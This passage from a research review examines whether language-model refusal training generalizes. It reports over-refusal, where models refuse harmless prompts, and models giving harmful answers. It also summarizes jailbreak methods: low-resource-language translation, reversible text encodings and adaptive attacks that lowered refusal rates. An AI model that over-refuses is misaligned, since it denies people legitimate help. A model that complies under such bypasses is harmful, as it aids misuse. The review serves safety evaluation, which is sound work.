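Averaged over the constitutions, narrow training produced about two-thirds as much improvement as broad training did on chemical and biological requests, and 86% as much on misinformation. The helpful-only model answered nearly all of these requests, so its existing refusals can't explain the results.

Distance still affected how often requests were refused. Harmful answers to chemical and biological requests were about four times as common after training only on harassment as after broad training, even though both used 500 safety examples. Harmful answers to misinformation requests were about twice as common after training only on illegal acts as after broad training.

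The chemical and biological requests may also be closer to the training data than their label suggests. Del Pinal and colleagues illustrate the category with a question about where to buy party drugs. They also didn't remove chemical or biological examples from the training data on illegal acts, and training on that data cut the rate of harmful answers in the category to between 4.8% and 14.3%, about as low as broad training did.

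Blanket refusal is harder to rule out, because the test set contains only harmful requests. The narrow copies didn't refuse everything, since they answered many of 360 harmless questions about ethics. For instance, copies trained on duty-based answers endorsed duty-based ethics on at least 94% of the relevant questions. But harmless questions about chemistry would be a better control.

Del Pinal and colleagues think that more than a notion of harm generalizes. On their account, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects one of them. Examples about harassment teach the model to be the kind of assistant that also refuses to help with weapons. As evidence, they found that most of the narrow copies adopted the particular ethical views of their constitution, rather than only behaving better in general. If this is right, the distance between two requests may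 matter less than whether the same character would refuse both.

### A mechanism shared across harms

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a possible reason why safety training carries over from one kind of harm to another. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, and setting them to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks that kept the model from refusing.

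They then chose the weights using only one kind of harm and tested the model on another. When the two kinds were malware and privacy violations, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data, since these belong to both. In almost every pair, removing the weights chosen with one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers about the other. So these models don't use a completely separate mechanism for each kind of harm.

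Safety training seems to help create this arrangement. The weights for harmful answers were easier to separate from those for useful abilities in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions. In OLMo 3 7B, the separation grew gradually over the stages of training.

This makes general learning more plausible, but the shared mechanism produces harmful answers rather than refusals. Orgad and colleagues found that it is largely independent of the refusal mechanism, since disabling either one left the other mostly intact. A model could therefore use the same mechanism to write all harmful answers and still need separate examples to learn to refuse each kind.

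Refusal seems to depend on both a general signal of harm and signals for specific kinds of harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) took the directions in a model's activations that represent particular kinds of harm and removed the part they share with harm in general. The remainder could still represent harmfulness and cause refusals, though its effect on refusal varied more between the three models tested. If so, a new kind of harm would trigger the general signal but might lack a specific one, which could explain why narrow training works less well than broad training.

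### Training only on plain requests

Refusal training may also spread from plain requests to jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that learns to strengthen or weaken the output of some of a model's attention heads, depending on the prompt, without changing the model's weights. One version learned from only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 benign ones. For a second version, two families of jailbreak replaced some of the plain requests. The table gives averages over five models. The harmful test prompts were plain requests and eight families of jailbreak, in equal numbers.

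| Defence | Harmful prompts refused | Ordinary prompts answered | Harmless but alarming prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| AttentionSwitch, plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| AttentionSwitch, all three families | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, all three families | 96.1% | 24.6% | 81.6% |

Including jailbreaks in the training data raised the average refusal rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so the defence apparently didn't need training examples in an attack's format to refuse that attack.

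However, the five models refused 43% to 87% of the harmful prompts without any defence, and their developers may have trained them on similar jailbreaks. The defence also learned from refusals that each model already produced, so it may have strengthened an existing tendency without extending it to new formats. Repeating the experiment on a base model, or on a helpful-only model like the one Del Pinal and colleagues used, would help distinguish these possibilities.

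Fully fine-tuned models refused almost as many harmful prompts as models trained with AttentionSwitch, but they could answer only a quarter of benign ones. On harmful prompts alone, the two methods would look about equally good.

Even these benign prompts aren't a complete control. They were ordinary instructions and harmless questions that sound alarming, and none had the extra text that jailbreaks add to a request. A defence that refused any prompt with such text, harmful or not, could get the same scores as AttentionSwitch. The control also needed harmless requests in the jailbreak formats.

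### Refusing what is unfamiliar

Translation provides better evidence about blanket refusal because it can put harmful and harmless prompts into the same unfamiliar form. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared refusals by four models in English and five Indic languages. In all 20 comparisons, one for each model in each Indic language, the model refused significantly more harmless prompts in the Indic language than in English. Refusals of harmful prompts differed significantly in only ten of the 20 comparisons, with increases in some and decreases in others.

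A less familiar language probably makes models more cautious in general but also worse at recognising harm, with the balance varying by model and language. If it only made them more cautious, refusals of harmful prompts should have risen too. The extra caution might not cause many refusals. The models refused only 1.5% to 2.8% of harmless prompts in English, and multiplying the odds of refusal by five would raise a rate of 2% to only about 9%.

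Some models show almost no blanket refusal. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall and 2% in Zulu, its highest rate. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Refusals were far more common in *TukaBench* (2026), which tested benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and models often refused about half of them. The clearest difference between English and the African languages was in irrelevant or incoherent answers, not refusals. The subject and wording of a harmless prompt can evidently affect refusal more than its language does, so ordinary medical questions would be a poor control for requests about weapons.

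### Requests the model can't understand

A model can look perfectly safe because it doesn't understand what it is being asked. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote text using a fixed, reversible rule that kept its meaning but gave it a form the models hadn't learned. They tested Llama 3 8B before and after training it on only benign examples to read this form. The table gives the range of its scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its harmful compliance rate.

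| Llama 3 8B | Test scores, ordinary text | Test scores, rewritten text | Harmful answers, ordinary text | Harmful answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the form | 51–84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After learning it | 42–70% | 42–73% | 1.7% | 40.3% |

By any measure based on the text, the rewritten requests were equally far from the refusal examples in both rows. They were safe at first only because the model couldn't read them. After the training, the model still gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary text, so the training hadn't simply destroyed its refusals. Some of its safety training may have carried over to the new form, because about 60% of the rewritten requests still didn't get a harmful answer.

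The pattern extends beyond one small model to two commercial models, both now superseded, which learned the form without any change to their weights. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 43% of rewritten requests and 2.3% of ordinary ones. Claude 4 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 12% of rewritten requests and no ordinary ones.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues also corrupted the rewritten text with random errors before training and testing models on it. With two types of error, test scores and harmful answers both fell to almost nothing as errors became more frequent. With a third type, test scores fell to about zero, but 36% of harmful requests still got a harmful answer. A model may grasp the gist of a request even when it can't read an exam question accurately enough to answer it. A better comprehension check would ask the model to say what each request is for. *Disentangling Language Effects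 on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used such a check on AI agents, and found that smaller models did less harm in lower-resource languages only on requests they hadn't understood.

Sometimes a request loses its meaning in translation, before it reaches the model. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models in English and four African languages. When they sent single translated requests, only one model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language. The choice of language affected whether answers were harmful, harmless or unrelated to the request, but it had no significant effect when answers were classed only as harmful or not. The clearest effect of language was therefore on how often the models gave unrelated answers.

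Harmful answers were much more common in longer conversations. Marx and Dunaiski first used machine translations, then had human testers correct the opening message and continue the conversation. To measure translation quality, they translated the prompts back into English and calculated a BLEU score, which is 1 if the result matches the original exactly.

| Language | Average BLEU score | Harmful, machine translation | Harmful, human testers |
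|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 0.52 | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 0.50 | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 0.48 | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The rate of harmful answers rose with translation quality, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the quality measure. The models also gave more unrelated and nonsensical answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation, not stronger safety training, probably explains the lower rates of harmful answers in those two languages.

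This is plausible, but the correlations seem to compare only four languages, and with so few data points none of them is statistically significant. The human testers' results are weaker evidence than they appear, because harmful answers rose by 15 percentage points in English, where there was no translation to correct, compared with 12 to 13 in isiZulu and isiXhosa. The testers could adapt to what the model said, which may account for most of the increase in every language.

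### Earlier training and misleading distances

The untrained-model control is imperfect because base models already refuse some harmful requests, 15% to 48% of them in *SafeEvo* (2026). The rate depends heavily on how the answer begins. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the base version of OLMo 3 7B on safe and unsafe requests. An apologetic opening made it refuse both kinds, while another opening made it refuse more selectively. The model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the unsafe requests with one opening and 0.2% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Researchers should therefore test a base model with several openings, since a single one could make it look almost completely safe or quite dangerous.

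Starting from a released chat model makes the problem worse. Kim and Kim worked mainly with base models because developers hadn't disclosed the safety data used to train the chat versions, whose behaviour varied widely. One chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

Writing new test prompts only partly helps. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used new prompts because public safety data may have been in its models' pretraining text. It confirmed that none of them exactly matched a prompt in its earlier data. An exact comparison misses paraphrases, and no comparison can cover training data that a developer keeps secret.

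A distance measure can mislead in a similar way. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), the harmless recordings closest to harmful requests were mostly about unrelated subjects. Some were at a distance of zero, apparently because synthetic voices had produced similar sounds. The same measure could also place two recordings of one harmful request far apart because the speakers sound different. A model that refused both would then seem to have generalized a long way.

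A second metric can reveal this, but researchers should choose it before they see the results. With enough metrics, they could probably find one that places any given refused request close to the training data. The claim that refusal depends on distance could then not be tested.

### What a safe result supports

Even without controls, a safe result helps estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a certain kind of prompt. If none of n randomly chosen prompts gets a harmful answer, the true rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred safe answers in French are therefore compatible with a harmful compliance rate of up to about 3%. This holds whichever of the five explanations is correct, and it may be all a developer needs to know about the current version of a model.

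A model's safety on distant requests doesn't show that the next version will be safe on them too. A model that is safe because it reads Zulu badly may become less safe as its Zulu improves. One that is safe because it refuses most unfamiliar requests may become less safe when the developer tries to make it more helpful. Developers should repeat the test after either change, even if they haven't touched the safety training.

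High refusal rates on fixed prompts also don't show that a model will resist an attacker who searches for failures. Obidov and colleagues tested the version of AttentionSwitch trained only on plain requests against two families of jailbreak. It refused about 95% of prompts written in advance, but 85% when the attacks could adapt to the defended model.

To conclude that refusal training itself generalized, researchers need evidence that the model understands the distant requests, answers matched benign ones, and would have given harmful answers without the training. They also need a second metric to confirm that the requests are distant in a way that matters. Even then, they couldn't conclude that distance is irrelevant unless the training worked as well on distant requests as on near ones. In the study by Del Pinal and colleagues, it worked less well on distant requests, although the narrowly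 trained models avoided harmful answers to most requests about subjects missing from their safety data.
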